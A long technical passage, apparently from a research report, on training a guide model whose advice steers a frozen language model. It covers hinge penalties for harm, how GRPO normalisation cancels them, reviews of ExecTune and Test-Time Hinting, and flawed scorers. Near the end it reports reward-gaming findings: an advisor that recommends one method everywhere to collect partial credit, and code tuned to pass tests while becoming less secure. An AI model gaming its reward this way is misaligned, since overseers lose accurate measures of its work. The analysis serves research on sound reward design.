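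A confidence bound adjusts the margin to the amount of data, so the developer penalises a drop only by the amount that exceeds what luck could plausibly explain. With 8 runs on each side and success rates near 0.5, a drop must exceed 0.41 to cross a one-sided 95% bound, which means at least four fewer successes out of eight. If the true success rate fell from 0.9 to 0.85, a typical result would cross the bound only with about 235 runs on each side. Confidence bounds are therefore useful for catching severe harms but are a poor training signal for small, common ones.

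Lingam and colleagues analyse a related test for choosing the advice that the guide imitates before reinforcement learning begins. They run the downstream model K times with each piece of advice and accept the advice if the model's success rate reaches a threshold. If the true success rate is at least η below the threshold, the chance of accepting the advice is at most e^(−2Kη²). With eight runs, advice that falls short by 0.3 could still pass up to 24% of the time. Lowering that bound to 5% takes 17 runs, or 150 if the shortfall is 0.1.

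No formula can remove the hinge's bias completely. With a fixed number of independent runs, the expected value of any estimate is a polynomial in p and q, and a polynomial can't have a corner. But a developer can choose which way the estimate errs. One option is to use half of the runs to decide whether the advice seems harmful and the other half to measure the difference. Advice with no effect then has an expected penalty of zero, because the runs that measure the difference played no part in the decision. (The measured difference has to count even when it shows a gain, since cutting it off at zero would bring the bias back.)

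This method underestimates harm on average. For the fall from 0.9 to 0.85, with four runs on each side to decide whether there is harm and another four to measure it, the expected measured harm is 0.017 instead of 0.05. The developer can partly compensate by raising κ. The method seems reasonable when the main worry is that the guide will learn to stay silent.

### Sharing the random draws

The developer can shrink the chance penalty by using the same random numbers for the runs with and without advice, a method statisticians call common random numbers. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible token, and a sampler uses random numbers to pick one. Each run on its own still follows the model's ordinary probabilities, so p and q don't change.

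The expected measured harm becomes p(1 − q) − c, where c is the covariance between the two results, a measure of how much they tend to be right or wrong together. At p = q = 0.5, a correlation of 0.4 between the results gives c = 0.1 and lowers the expected measured harm from 0.25 to 0.15.

In the best case, sharing random draws removes the bias. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) consider two models that each answer with one of two tokens, one better than the other. They assume that if the sampler picks a token, it would still pick that token on the same random draw if the token were more probable and its rivals less probable. The default sampler in the PyTorch software library has this property. With independent draws, the model that is more likely to be right loses to the other with probability p(1 − q), where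 q is its own success rate and p is the other model's. With shared draws, it never loses, and it wins with probability q − p.

The proof depends only on the two sets of token probabilities, so it also applies to one model with and without advice. For a yes-or-no question answered in a single token, the expected harm measured from one pair of runs with shared random draws is therefore exactly max(0, p − q). This preserves the hinge's bend at p = q without repeated runs, and a single unguided run can be the baseline for all eight pieces of advice.

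Sharing random draws between runs helps less with longer answers. Corvelo Benz and colleagues compared models of different sizes on multiple-choice questions in computer science and needed 40% fewer samples with shared draws to reach the same accuracy. The saving ranged from 75% for very similar models to almost zero for very different ones. If advice changes the first line of a long solution, the two runs probably become more like very different models, because the same random numbers then select among different words. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) describes a similar problem in simulations of epidemics, where one extra infection can shift all the later draws, so that the same events in the two simulations no longer get the same random numbers.

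Some training methods already use shared draws. *FlowCred* (2026) compares candidate prompts for text-to-video systems on matched seeds (a seed is the number that fixes a program's random draws). It shows that matching lowers the variance of the average difference by 2c/M when c is positive, where M is the number of runs per prompt and c is the covariance between the two prompts' scores on the same seed. By the same formula, matching increases the variance when c is negative. *Cord* (2026) proves that sharing draws can't increase the variance of the difference in reward between two actions sampled independently from the same policy. In a guide's training, this result covers comparisons between two pieces of advice for the same prompt, but not comparisons with the unguided run.

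The main obstacle is access to the downstream model. Corvelo Benz and colleagues' method needs next-token probabilities, but a customer of a closed model may have at most a seed setting, and even that may not work. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) reports that its API provider gave varying results with the seed fixed. Shared draws are therefore most practical when the downstream model has open weights or its provider trains the guide.

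The developer should also use new random draws for each prompt. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) shows that reusing one seed across a set of multiple-choice questions pushed a model's answers towards the same letters. When this happens, random variation no longer averages out across prompts.

Setting the downstream model to always pick the most likely token also removes sampling randomness. But Wang points out that lowering the randomness can change the average score, whereas averaging repeated runs doesn't. The guide would then train against a model that behaves differently from the one users get.

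### Using several models or a predictor

Hou and colleagues sent each of eight hints to three downstream models and averaged the three rewards, partly to reduce noise. They also argue that averaging across models discourages hints that exploit one model's quirks. The method takes 24 guided calls per prompt, the same number as running each hint three times on one model.

Averaging over models doesn't remove the bias if each reward already includes a penalty. If all three models have p = q = 0.5, each has an expected penalty of 0.25κ with single runs, and so does their average. Averaging the scores before applying the hinge would reduce the bias, but a 30-point loss for users of one model would then go unpenalised if the other two models each gained 30 points.

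A learned predictor of p uses information from other prompts. If the downstream model fails most questions about foreign tax credits, p is probably low for a new question about them too. Hou and colleagues' failure predictor shows that this kind of learning is possible, but they mainly tested how well it ranks questions by risk. A predictor can rank questions well and still give wrong probabilities. If it estimates p as 0.8 when the true value is 0.6, advice with no effect will look like a 20-point loss, and more guided runs won't correct this.

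The predictor is more useful when combined with actual runs. For example, if the developer treats a prediction of 0.8 as worth eight runs, and four of eight real runs are right, the combined estimate is 0.65. Li, Wu and Shi use models of this kind for both sides of the comparison, estimating the average outcome and its spread under each action from many patients. The developer could similarly train a second predictor to estimate q from the prompt and the advice. That would address the bias, which a predictor of p alone can't do. But the guide might learn to write advice that the second predictor overrates, so the developer would need to check that predictor's estimates regularly against real runs.

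### Keeping only prompts with unanimous baselines

Hou and colleagues ran each model three times per question without hints and trained only on cases where all three answers were right or all three were wrong. This filter removes many of the prompts where luck matters most. A prompt with p = 0.5 passes a quarter of the time, while one with p = 0.98 passes 94% of the time.

However, three matching results don't prove that the model will always succeed or always fail on a prompt. If its probability of answering correctly is p = 0.8, the prompt counts as "always right" in 51% of cases, but a fourth run without a hint would still fail a fifth of the time. If the model fails on that run after reading a hint that had no effect, the hint appears to have caused harm. Similarly, a prompt with p = 0.2 can count as "always wrong", and a lucky fourth answer looks like a repair. Hou and colleagues read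 40 apparently harmful cases and found some in which the hint was sound and the failure may have come from an unstable answer.

The larger loss from filtering is that it removes from training most of the prompts where the model is undecided, which is where advice has the most influence. Users will still send prompts like these. If bad advice divides the odds of success by four, a success rate of 0.98 falls by about 5.5 percentage points, while a rate of 0.5 falls by 30. The guide may learn to leave the model alone on prompts it usually gets right and to try to change its answers on those it usually gets wrong, without learning what to do in between. Harm measured on the remaining prompts will also be a poor estimate of harm on the removed ones.

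A developer who can afford extra runs can use them on the mixed prompts instead of discarding those prompts. Prompts where the baseline runs all agree need only one or two runs per piece of advice, because chance adds little to their measured harm. The mixed prompts need more runs both with and without advice. One or two right answers out of three give only a rough estimate of the baseline, and, as shown above, a single guided run would remove the hinge's bend however good that estimate was.

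## Training the guide with the penalty, and what published experiments show

Once the developer has an estimate of p and a score for each piece of advice, GRPO turns them into a change in the guide's weights. One update on one prompt works like this:

1. The guide samples a group of, say, eight pieces of advice.
2. The downstream model answers the prompt with each piece, and the scorer marks the answers.
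3. The training code computes a reward for each piece, here the score minus the hinge penalty.
4. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. The result is called the advantage.
5. It adjusts the guide's weights so that advice with a positive advantage becomes more likely and advice with a negative advantage becomes less likely, in proportion to the advantage.

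Most versions also limit how much one update can change the guide and penalise it for drifting too far from the model it started as. The fourth step matters most for the hinge penalty because it can remove the penalty completely.

### How GRPO can cancel the penalty

Suppose the downstream model answers once with each of eight pieces of advice and gets three right. Suppose also that κ is 2 and that the whole group shares an estimate of 0.75 for p. Each of the five wrong answers gets a penalty of 2 × 0.75 = 1.5, and the three right answers get none.

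| | Advice followed by a right answer | Advice followed by a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reward without the penalty | 1 | 0 |
| Advantage without the penalty | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| Reward with the penalty | 1 | −1.5 |
| Advantage with the penalty | +1.29 | −0.77 |

The advantages are identical, so the guide learns exactly what it would have learned without the penalty. To see why, write y for the score of a single guided run (1 or 0) and b for the estimated baseline. Then

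reward = y − κ × max(0, b − y) = (1 + κb) × y − κb.

Within a group, κ and b are constant. Subtracting the average removes −κb, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the factor 1 + κb. Only y is left, whatever the values of κ and b. (Some implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, which leaves a trace of κ too small to matter.)

The same thing happens with any reward that takes only two values within a group, as long as right answers get the higher one. A developer could set κ to 1 or to 100 and see no difference in the trained guide.

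The guide also learns nothing under GRPO from the groups with the most harm. Suppose the downstream model gets a prompt right 90% of the time without advice and 20% of the time with it. In about one group in six, all eight answers are wrong. Every piece of advice in that group gets the same large penalty, so subtracting the average makes every advantage zero and the group doesn't change the guide.

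### Averaging the guided runs

If the downstream model answers several times with each piece of advice, the averaged scores can take more than two values and the hinge no longer cancels. Suppose the baseline is 0.75 and a group of four pieces of advice has average scores of 0.25, 0.75, 0.75 and 1. The advantages are:

| Score with advice | κ = 0 | κ = 2 | Very large κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −1.61 | −1.71 | −1.73 |
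| 0.75 (two pieces) | +0.23 | +0.45 | +0.58 |
| 1.00 | +1.15 | +0.81 | +0.58 |

The penalty hardly changes the advantage of the harmful advice. It mainly lowers the advantage of the best advice and raises that of advice that does no harm. When κ is very large, the guide no longer learns from this group to prefer helpful advice to harmless advice, which defeats the purpose of a one-sided penalty.

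The hinge also has an effect only if the group includes scores on both sides of the baseline. If every piece of advice in the group lowers the score, the reward for each piece is (1 + κ)q − κp, which is again linear in q, so the normalisation removes κ. If every piece raises the score, the penalty is zero.

This changes the result of the example with assertive and gentle advice, where neither style raises the score on easy prompts and both do on hard prompts. Under standard GRPO, κ therefore has no effect in that example, even if the developer knows every score exactly. Training still favours gentle advice, because dividing by the standard deviation makes the five-point difference on easy prompts count as much as the 30-point difference on hard ones, and four out of five prompts are easy. With single runs and large groups, the two kinds of prompt have almost equal and opposite effects on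 training. The normalisation can therefore have more effect than the penalty on how much harm the guide learns to do.

### Leaving out the standard deviation

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, propose a version called Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the group's average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They dropped the division to avoid giving extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, not to address harm. Rewards on those questions vary little, so dividing by their standard deviation increases the weight.

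*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives a formula for this bias. With right-or-wrong rewards and large groups, standard GRPO in effect maximises 2 × arcsin(√s), where s is the success rate, instead of s itself. On that scale, a rise from 90% to 95% counts almost twice as much as a rise from 50% to 55%. A rare failure on an easy prompt therefore has a large effect on training even without a penalty for harm. If seven of eight answers are right, the advice that led to the wrong one gets an advantage of −2.65, compared with −1 when half of the answers are wrong. But a rare success on a hard prompt gets an equally large positive advantage, so training encourages risky advice on hard prompts as strongly as it encourages careful advice on easy ones.

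With Dr. GRPO and one guided run per piece of advice, the factor 1 + κb remains. At κ = 2, a prompt with a baseline of 0.9 gets a weight of 2.8, and one with a baseline of 0.1 gets 1.2. The penalty therefore reweights the prompts, but it still has no bend at q = p. For the hinge to work as designed, a developer needs to average several guided runs per piece of advice and also skip the division by the group's standard deviation.

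Other methods preserve the factor too. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, shows that comparing each output with the average of the others in its group gives the same result as Dr. GRPO, apart from a constant (8/7 for groups of eight). Dividing by the standard deviation of a whole batch of prompts, which Liu and colleagues describe as the usual practice, keeps the relative weights of different prompts. As a side effect, larger rewards count for more against the penalty for drifting from the starting model, so a guide trained with κ = 2 may drift further than one trained with κ = 0. A fair comparison would have to allow for this.

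Dr. GRPO removes a second bias that could matter for advice. Standard GRPO divides each output's contribution by its length, so it penalizes each word of a long failure less than each word of a short one. Liu and colleagues found that this leads models to write longer and longer wrong answers. The same bias could lead a guide to write longer harmful advice, but they tested their method only on mathematical reasoning.

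### Other terms in the reward, and separate baselines

The penalty also increases the weight of the score relative to other terms in the reward. Suppose the reward includes a judge's rating between 0 and 1, with a weight of 0.2. Without a penalty, the difference between a right and a wrong answer changes the reward five times as much as the difference between the best and worst ratings. With κ = 2 and a baseline of 0.9, it changes the reward 14 times as much. The normalisation keeps this ratio, so the penalty trains the guide more to improve results and less to impress the judge.

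However, it does this only in groups with both right and wrong answers. If all eight answers are wrong, the penalty is the same for each and cancels out, so the ratings alone determine the advantages. Dividing by the standard deviation then magnifies tiny differences between ratings. The guide learns to get higher ratings from the judge on a prompt where all of its advice was followed by wrong answers.

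A developer might try to avoid the cancellation by running a fresh unguided baseline for each piece of advice. A right answer then gets a reward of 1, while a wrong answer gets 0 if the unguided run also failed and −κ if it succeeded. Whether a wrong answer gets 0 or −κ depends only on luck in the unguided run, which the advice can't influence.

Suppose three of eight pieces of advice lead to right answers, and the unguided run succeeds in three of the other five cases. With κ = 2, the three pieces that led to right answers get an advantage of +1.04, and the three that appear to have done harm get −1.23. The remaining two get +0.28, so training makes them more likely even though both led to wrong answers.

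The one systematic effect of separate baselines is to weaken the learning signal, mostly on hard prompts. At κ = 2 in large groups, the average push towards better advice keeps about 98% of its strength when p and q are both 0.9, but only 53% when both are 0.1. This shifts the guide's training towards easy prompts, much as the penalty would, but by adding noise to the hard ones. Dropping the standard deviation achieves the same shift without the noise or the extra calls.

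### ExecTune

ExecTune, which Lingam and colleagues developed at Amazon Web Services, is the closest method to the one described so far. They call the guide's advice a strategy and argue that its value is limited by how well the downstream model can carry it out. Training has two stages.

In the first stage, a strong model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sees a problem with its solution and writes a strategy. The downstream model then tries to solve the problem using that strategy. If the attempt fails, the strong model revises the strategy using feedback, for a few rounds. The guide then learns to imitate the strategies that worked through supervised fine-tuning.

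In the second stage, the guide trains with GRPO in groups of eight. The reward is

F × (R + β + γJ − κ × max(0, p − q)).

Here F is 1 for a strategy in the required format and 0 otherwise, R is the task score, β is the formatting bonus, and J is the judge's rating, from 0 to 1, with weight γ.

The guide was Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model. For mathematics, the downstream model was Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the problems came from GSM8K. For code, it was the older Claude 3 Haiku. The code guide trained on 800 problems from a collection called KodCode, and Lingam and colleagues tested it on another 200 and on HumanEval, which played no part in training. The percentages of problems solved were:

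| | GSM8K | KodCode | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide model alone | 73.39 | 47.47 | 71.39 |
| Downstream model alone | 70.89 | 68.69 | 73.17 |
| With retrieved worked examples | 75.97 | 75.25 | 68.67 |
| With the untrained guide | 73.46 | 72.56 | 79.27 |
| With the guide after imitation only | 81.05 | 76.73 | 84.15 |
| With a guide trained by the Advisor Models method | 84.61 | 79.29 | 79.88 |
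| With the ExecTune guide | 93.56 | 84.00 | 91.46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, alone | 90.90 | 83.33 | 84.15 |

These are large gains. On all three sets, the cheap model with the ExecTune guide did at least as well as the stronger model alone. ExecTune's lead over the Advisor Models method is least certain on KodCode, where it is about nine problems, compared with 19 out of 164 on HumanEval.

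High accuracy also limits how much harm the guide can have done. On GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, the downstream model got 935 right alone, and with the ExecTune guide it got only 85 wrong. The advice can therefore have turned at most 85 of the 935 right answers wrong, a harm rate of 9.1%. For the Advisor Models guide, the limit is 203 of 935, or 21.7%. Lingam and colleagues don't report the actual harm rates, which could be much lower.

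The results don't show that the penalty helped. ExecTune differs from the Advisor Models method in its imitation stage, format rule, judge and penalty, and any of these could account for its lead. A closer comparison is with the guide trained only by imitation. The second stage adds 12.5 points to that guide's score on GSM8K and a little over seven on each code test, but it introduced reinforcement learning on the task score along with the format rule, the judge and the penalty. Isolating the penalty would require a second guide trained in the same way with κ = 0, which the paper doesn't include. The paper also doesn't give the number of unguided runs behind each estimate of p.

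The paper is inconsistent about whether the training runs used the penalty. The main text and the full description in the appendix include it, but the summary of the algorithm refers to an earlier formula that has only the task score and the format terms. That cross-reference is probably a mistake, since the earlier formula also lacks the judge.

If the penalty was included, it may have done less than Lingam and colleagues intended. They describe their algorithm as GRPO and don't mention leaving out the division by the standard deviation. If they ran the downstream model once for each strategy and used one baseline per prompt, then among well-formatted strategies the penalty would only have changed how much results counted relative to the judge's ratings. It would also have lowered the reward for well-formatted strategies that failed, relative to badly formatted ones, which always earn zero.

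According to the paper's main theorem, the gap between the guided system and a strong model shrinks as the downstream model carries out strategies more reliably. The theorem doesn't include the downstream model's unguided score, so it can't be used to determine when advice does harm.

Some of the gain on GSM8K may come from the guide model doing part of the mathematics itself, since it scored higher alone than the model it was advising. The judge is supposed to prevent the guide from handing over the final answer, but useful intermediate work could still get through. Some of the gain may also come from the scoring, which requires an exact match. A strategy that leads the downstream model to present its answer in the expected form would raise the score without improving the mathematics.

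Lingam and colleagues also protected against harm through the prompt, independently of the reward. The prompt allows the downstream model to ignore the strategy and use its own approach if that seems better. This permission could reduce harm with any guide, trained or not. They tested ExecTune only on tasks with a single strategy and a single answer, so their results don't show how it would work for an agent that gets advice repeatedly.

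### Test-Time Hinting

Hou and colleagues do report harm rates. Their four-billion-parameter guide writes hints for multiple-choice questions about images. Each hint has to contrast two plausible answers without revealing which is right. In one example, Claude 4.5 Haiku mistook three people sitting in a fire department's vehicle for firefighters. After a hint to check whether they wore uniforms or casual summer clothes, it correctly answered that they were visitors.

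Training again begins with imitation. GPT-5 is given the question, the right answer and the downstream model's response, and writes a hint. A second copy of GPT-5 removes anything in the hint that gives away the answer. The downstream model then tries the question again, and the process repeats up to three times. The guide trains on hints that corrected a wrong answer or left a right one correct. Building this data for about 17,000 questions, including the calls for reinforcement learning, cost about $260.

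The second stage trains the guide with GRPO, using the rewards described earlier, averaged over the three downstream models. The reward is +1 when a wrong answer becomes right, 0 when a right answer stays right, −1 when a right answer becomes wrong and −0.5 when a wrong answer stays wrong.

The table shows accuracy on 1,145 test questions, with the harm rate in brackets:

| Downstream model | No hints | Untrained guide | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
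|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 78.25% | 79.48% (5.58%) | 82.88% (8.04%) | 84.28% (6.03%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 82.88% | 84.19% (4.43%) | 89.78% (4.11%) | 90.57% (3.48%) |
| GPT-5 Nano | 84.37% | 84.19% (5.18%) | 87.07% (4.35%) | 88.12% (4.04%) |

Reinforcement learning lowered the harm rate for all three models, which works out to 18 fewer spoiled answers for Haiku, six fewer for Gemini and three fewer for GPT-5 Nano. Hou and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these differences, and the last two are small enough that they could be due to chance.

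For Haiku, most of this improvement came from undoing harm that imitation had caused. The untrained guide spoiled 50 of Haiku's right answers, the guide after imitation spoiled 72, and the finished guide spoiled 54. After imitation, the guide wrote much stronger hints, which nearly doubled the number of repairs but also spoiled more right answers. A plausible reason, suggested by Hou and colleagues, is that the imitation data contains only hints that worked, so it gives the guide no examples of harmful ones.

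They also say that the gain in accuracy from reinforcement learning comes largely from preserving right answers. This is true of the three models combined, which had 27 fewer spoiled answers and ten more repairs, but not of each one. Preserving right answers accounts for all of Haiku's gain, while nine of GPT-5 Nano's 12 extra right answers are repairs.

This comparison measures the effect of the whole reinforcement-learning stage, so it can't isolate the effect of penalising harm. A reward of 1 for every right answer and 0 for every wrong one would also teach the guide to avoid turning right answers into wrong ones. Hou and colleagues don't report results for a guide trained with that reward, so it is unknown how much the table of rewards contributed.

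The hints carried over to other models and questions, but the harm rate varied. For five downstream models not used in training, accuracy rose by 0.2 to 2.3 points, with harm rates between 2.3% and 7.0%. On three other sets of questions, the harm rate ranged from 1.0% to 16.0%. The highest rate was for Haiku on VCR, a set of questions about film stills. Out of 5,000 answers, the hints corrected about 660 and made about 493 wrong, so accuracy still rose by 3.3 points. Asking Haiku to think step by step, with no hint, gave a harm rate of 8.7% on the same questions.

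### Whether the values in the reward table matter

The earlier derivation also applies to Hou and colleagues' rewards. If there were only one downstream model, the reward for each hint on a question would be either 0 or −1 if the model was right without a hint, and either +1 or −0.5 if it was wrong. Standard GRPO would give the same advantages for either pair of values as for 1 and 0, so changing −0.5 to −1 or to 0 would make no difference.

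With three models, the values still cancel when all three had the same result at baseline. If all three were right, a hint's reward is the share of answers that stay right, minus 1. If all three were wrong, the reward is 1.5 times the share that become right, minus 0.5. Both rewards are linear in the number of right answers, so the normalisation removes the 1, the 1.5 and the 0.5. The values matter only when some models were right at baseline and others were wrong. This is true of at most half of the training questions, because all three models were right on the other half.

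Suppose two models were right without a hint and one was wrong. The table compares Hou and colleagues' reward with a hinge-based reward at κ = 1, which gives −2 when a hint turns a right answer wrong, +1 when it turns a wrong answer right, and 0 otherwise.

| Effect of the hint | Hou and colleagues' reward | Hinge-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs one answer and spoils none | +0.33 | +0.33 |
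| Repairs one answer and spoils one | 0 | −0.33 |
| Changes nothing | −0.17 | 0 |
| Repairs none and spoils one | −0.50 | −0.67 |

Hou and colleagues' reward scores a hint that repairs one model's answer and spoils another's higher than a hint that changes nothing. The hinge-based reward ranks them the other way round, and a reward for accuracy scores them equally because accuracy is the same in both cases. So on the only questions where the values matter, Hou and colleagues' reward makes the guide more likely to give a harmful hint than a reward for accuracy would.

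This also casts doubt on their argument that −1 would make the guide more assertive on hard questions. If every hint in a group fails in the same way, subtracting the average leaves no signal, whether the value is −1 or −0.5. A value of −1 could still encourage assertive hints on questions where the models differ at baseline, but the similar harm rates at values near −0.5 are consistent with the value having little influence.

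If they had left out the standard deviation, the value would matter on every question that at least one model got wrong at baseline. A value of −1 would then give such questions more weight in training, and their argument would be more convincing.

### Other systems trained against a baseline

No published experiment seems to compare two guides that differ only in whether training included a one-sided penalty. The most similar experiments train one model to help another and measure the improvement over a baseline.

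In *s3*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to search for documents that a frozen model then uses to answer questions. The searcher's reward, called Gain Beyond RAG, is the frozen model's accuracy with the searcher's documents minus its accuracy with the top three results of an ordinary search. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means giving a model retrieved text.) This difference can be negative, so in principle the reward penalises harm as much as it rewards improvement.

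In practice the reward never penalises harm. To save effort, Jiang and colleagues removed every question that the frozen model already answered correctly with the ordinary search (59% of the original set). The baseline score on every remaining question is 0, so the reward equals the accuracy. Because the gap can't be negative, a hinge penalty would also have been zero throughout training.

The searcher still improved accuracy on average. With Claude 3 Haiku as the frozen model, accuracy over six general question sets rose from 51.1% with the ordinary search to 58.9%, with gains on every set. On five sets of medical questions, with Wikipedia as the source, average accuracy rose from 65.1% to 68.3%, but on one of them, MMLU-Med, it fell from 77.9% to 76.0%. The ordinary search scored highest on that set, so a larger share of its answers could change from right to wrong. One small drop is weak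 evidence, but it is the kind of loss to expect from a searcher that was never trained on questions the baseline gets right.

Xia and colleagues similarly trained a model to write hints only for questions on which every unhinted attempt failed, so it also isn't trained to leave correct answers unchanged. But they run the second model several times with each hint and average the results, which shows that training can include the repeated runs a hinge needs.

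*Remember When It Matters* (2026) tests a memory model that decides when to remind a frozen agent of something from earlier in a long task. An untrained memory model lowered the agent's average reward from 0.709 to 0.693. Imitation training raised it to 0.720, and GRPO raised it further to 0.734. Training turned an average loss into a gain, as it did for Asawa and colleagues' tax guide.

*Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* (2026) trains only the model that writes memories and keeps the model that reads them fixed. If it trained both, a better answer might come from better reading instead of better memories. The same reasoning favours freezing the downstream model when measuring what a guide contributes.

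*CoReMem* (2026) studies coding agents that carry memories from one session to the next, and compares sessions with and without memory inside each training group. Each group of eight has four sessions without memory, three with a relevant memory and one with a memory from the wrong repository. A similar mix could help train guides that can stay silent. If the group includes some runs without advice, the outputs no longer all get the same reward when all the advice fails and the unguided runs succeed. The guide can then learn from the groups where advice does the most harm, which give no training signal under standard GRPO.

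Which advice helps also depends on the downstream model. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) compares two frozen models on research questions. One benefited more from advice to search for something specific, and the other from advice to answer with the evidence it already had. Advice to keep searching could therefore help the first model but lead the second to search unnecessarily.

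Running the downstream model during training can be too slow and expensive for any of these comparisons. In *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026), one run of the agent takes about four minutes and costs about a dollar, so the reward instead measures how closely the advice matches a teacher's. During one training run, this reward rose from 0.57 to 0.74 but didn't lead to better answers. The advisor had learned to recommend the same method for almost every question, because that method alone earned two thirds of the available credit for choosing a method.

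## Specifying the reward that the comparison uses

The hinge penalty compares two scores, so it can detect only harm that lowers the score. If a coding model's score is the share of tests its program passes, a guide receives no penalty for advice that makes the program easier to attack or more expensive to run.

A reward can omit cost even when the developers care about it. Lingam and colleagues state an objective that subtracts the cost of running both models from the task score, but the reward they train with has no cost term. It therefore does not penalise advice that doubles the length of an answer without changing its accuracy. The context files in Gloaguen and colleagues' study had a milder version of this effect, raising costs with no clear change in success.

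A reward based on tests can just as easily miss security. In *When Talk Isn't Code* (2026), the model Kimi-2.6 wrote three programs that reassemble network messages from fragments. All three passed every public test, yet 22 of 25 conclusive attacks on them succeeded, because the tests checked whether the programs reassembled valid messages but not whether they rejected malicious ones. Optimising for tests can also make security worse. Attacks on web software written by another model, MiniMax-2.5, succeeded 25% of the time when the model worked without tests and 42% when it could repair its code until the tests passed. Training a guide on test results alone could reduce security in the same way.

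### One penalty on the total, or one for each quality

Suppose a guide advises a model that writes web services, and the developer measures three things:

| | No advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Functional tests passed | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Security tests passed | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Cost per task | 10 cents | 14 cents |

If the reward is the functional test score alone, the advice raises it by 20 points. The developer might instead use a total, such as the average of the two test scores minus 0.005 for each cent of cost. The advice raises this total from 0.700 to 0.705, so a hinge penalty on it is zero at every κ, even though the services are less secure and cost 40% more.

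A separate hinge for each quality penalizes both losses. The reward becomes the total minus κₛ × 0.15 for security and κ_c × 4 for cost. The total is only 0.005 higher with the advice than without it, so any κₛ above 0.033 is enough to make the reward lower with the advice.

The single hinge is still the right one if the developer would really accept less security in exchange for more passed tests, at the rate the total implies. Separate hinges are for qualities that users shouldn't lose even when they gain something else. They require more decisions and more data:

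- Each quality needs its own scorer and its own unguided baseline.
- Each weight has to be in the right units. κₛ is a price per point of security and κ_c a price per cent, so the same number means different things in the two places.
- Chance adds false harm to every hinge, so the average false penalty grows with each quality added.

If some level of security is non-negotiable, a limit on security losses is easier to defend than a weight.

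Under GRPO, separate hinges have the advantage that the developer's choice of κ still has some effect. The normalisation can remove κ completely when there is a single right-or-wrong score, but with two qualities it removes only a common scale and preserves the balance between them. Suppose each quality is a single pass or fail that contributes 0.5 to the total, and only security has a hinge, with κₛ = 1 and a baseline of 0.8. Passing the functional test then adds 0.5 to the reward, while passing the security test adds 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3, or 2.6 times as much. The reward still has no bend at the baseline, so the penalty changes the relative weight of security and function but doesn't act as a true hinge.

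How much the choice of score matters is clear from an experiment by Farinha (2026), in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, which gave unmodified coding models a list of security requirements retrieved for each task. One part used BaxBench, a benchmark that runs functional tests on web applications and then attacks them. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 28 applications with the requirements and 28 without:

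- On functional tests, the number that passed fell from 26 to 21. Six applications went from passing to failing, a harm rate of 23%.
- On security, 17 applications had complete results both ways. Four were insecure only without the requirements and none only with them.
- On both together, the number that worked and resisted every attack went from 17 to 18, with six gains and five losses.

The same advice looks harmful, helpful or roughly neutral depending on which score is used. However, the samples are small, neither the security difference nor the combined one is statistically significant, and Farinha built the source of the requirements. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) found a similar trade-off with coding agents. Extra security guidance slightly increased the number of secure solutions but lowered functional correctness, and some solutions that had been both correct and secure became incorrect.

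A combined pass-or-fail score is simpler than separate hinges, but it can't reflect harm to an application that already fails one of the two tests. If the unguided application works but is insecure, it scores 0, and it still scores 0 if the advice also stops it working. *DualGauge* (2025), a benchmark that tests programs for both function and security, similarly found in an audit of 60 failed cases that neither kind of test reveals the other kind of failure.

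### When the scorer is wrong

Farinha found that four of the six applications that stopped passing BaxBench's functional tests were stricter than the task required. One required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test registers a user with the password "pass1". Another would not start because the benchmark supplied a secret key of only 11 characters. A third rejected a field the specification didn't mention, and the fourth rejected a request with no content type.

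In the password case, the unguided application accepts "pass1" and always passes, so p = 1. With the advice, it enforces a minimum length and always fails, so q = 0. A reward based on q alone gives 0, and the hinge lowers this to −κ. The guide therefore receives the largest possible penalty for correcting a flaw. Extra runs don't help, because they only measure the wrong quantity more precisely.

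Not every such case is a scorer error. An application that rejects an unexpected field may break software its customers already use, and some firms would rightly count that as harm. Someone has to decide what the product should do, and the tests have to reflect that decision.

Scoring errors that affect both answers equally do less harm because they cancel in the comparison. Two BaxBench scenarios have security tests that never return a result, so no application can pass with or without advice. The guide learns nothing from these scenarios, but it isn't misled. Errors do more harm when they depend on something the advice changes. When Farinha ran 59 DualGauge tasks with Claude Opus 4.7, a bug in the test software inserted a line above an import that has to come first, which stopped 22 of the programs written with the requirements from starting. The bug didn't change any of the results without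 the requirements. Before a three-line fix, 11 programs passed every functional and security test with the requirements and 12 passed without them. After the fix, 18 passed with the requirements.

Errors can also hide harm. In two of the DualGauge tasks, the model judging the results marked every security test as passed based on reading code that had never run.

The most useful check is to read a sample of the cases the scorer counts as harm before training on them. Farinha did something similar with 17 DualGauge tasks in which the code passed every security test but failed at least one functional test. Only two failures came from faults in the code. Seven came from tests that conflicted with a security requirement, four from details the task never stated, and four from the test environment. One person, who had designed the requirements, made these attributions after seeing the results, so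 a developer should have someone with no stake in the guide read the sample.

Writing the tests before seeing any answers also helps. In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026), a testing agent writes a functional test and a security test from the task description alone, before the coding agent starts. These tests can still be wrong, but they aren't fitted to the unguided model's typical answers.

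### When the scorer is another model

Many tasks have no tests, so developers use a language model to judge the answers. The judge's random errors make some harmless advice look harmful, just as random variation in the answers does. Averaging repeated judgments reduces these errors, but it doesn't remove the judge's biases toward certain kinds of answers.

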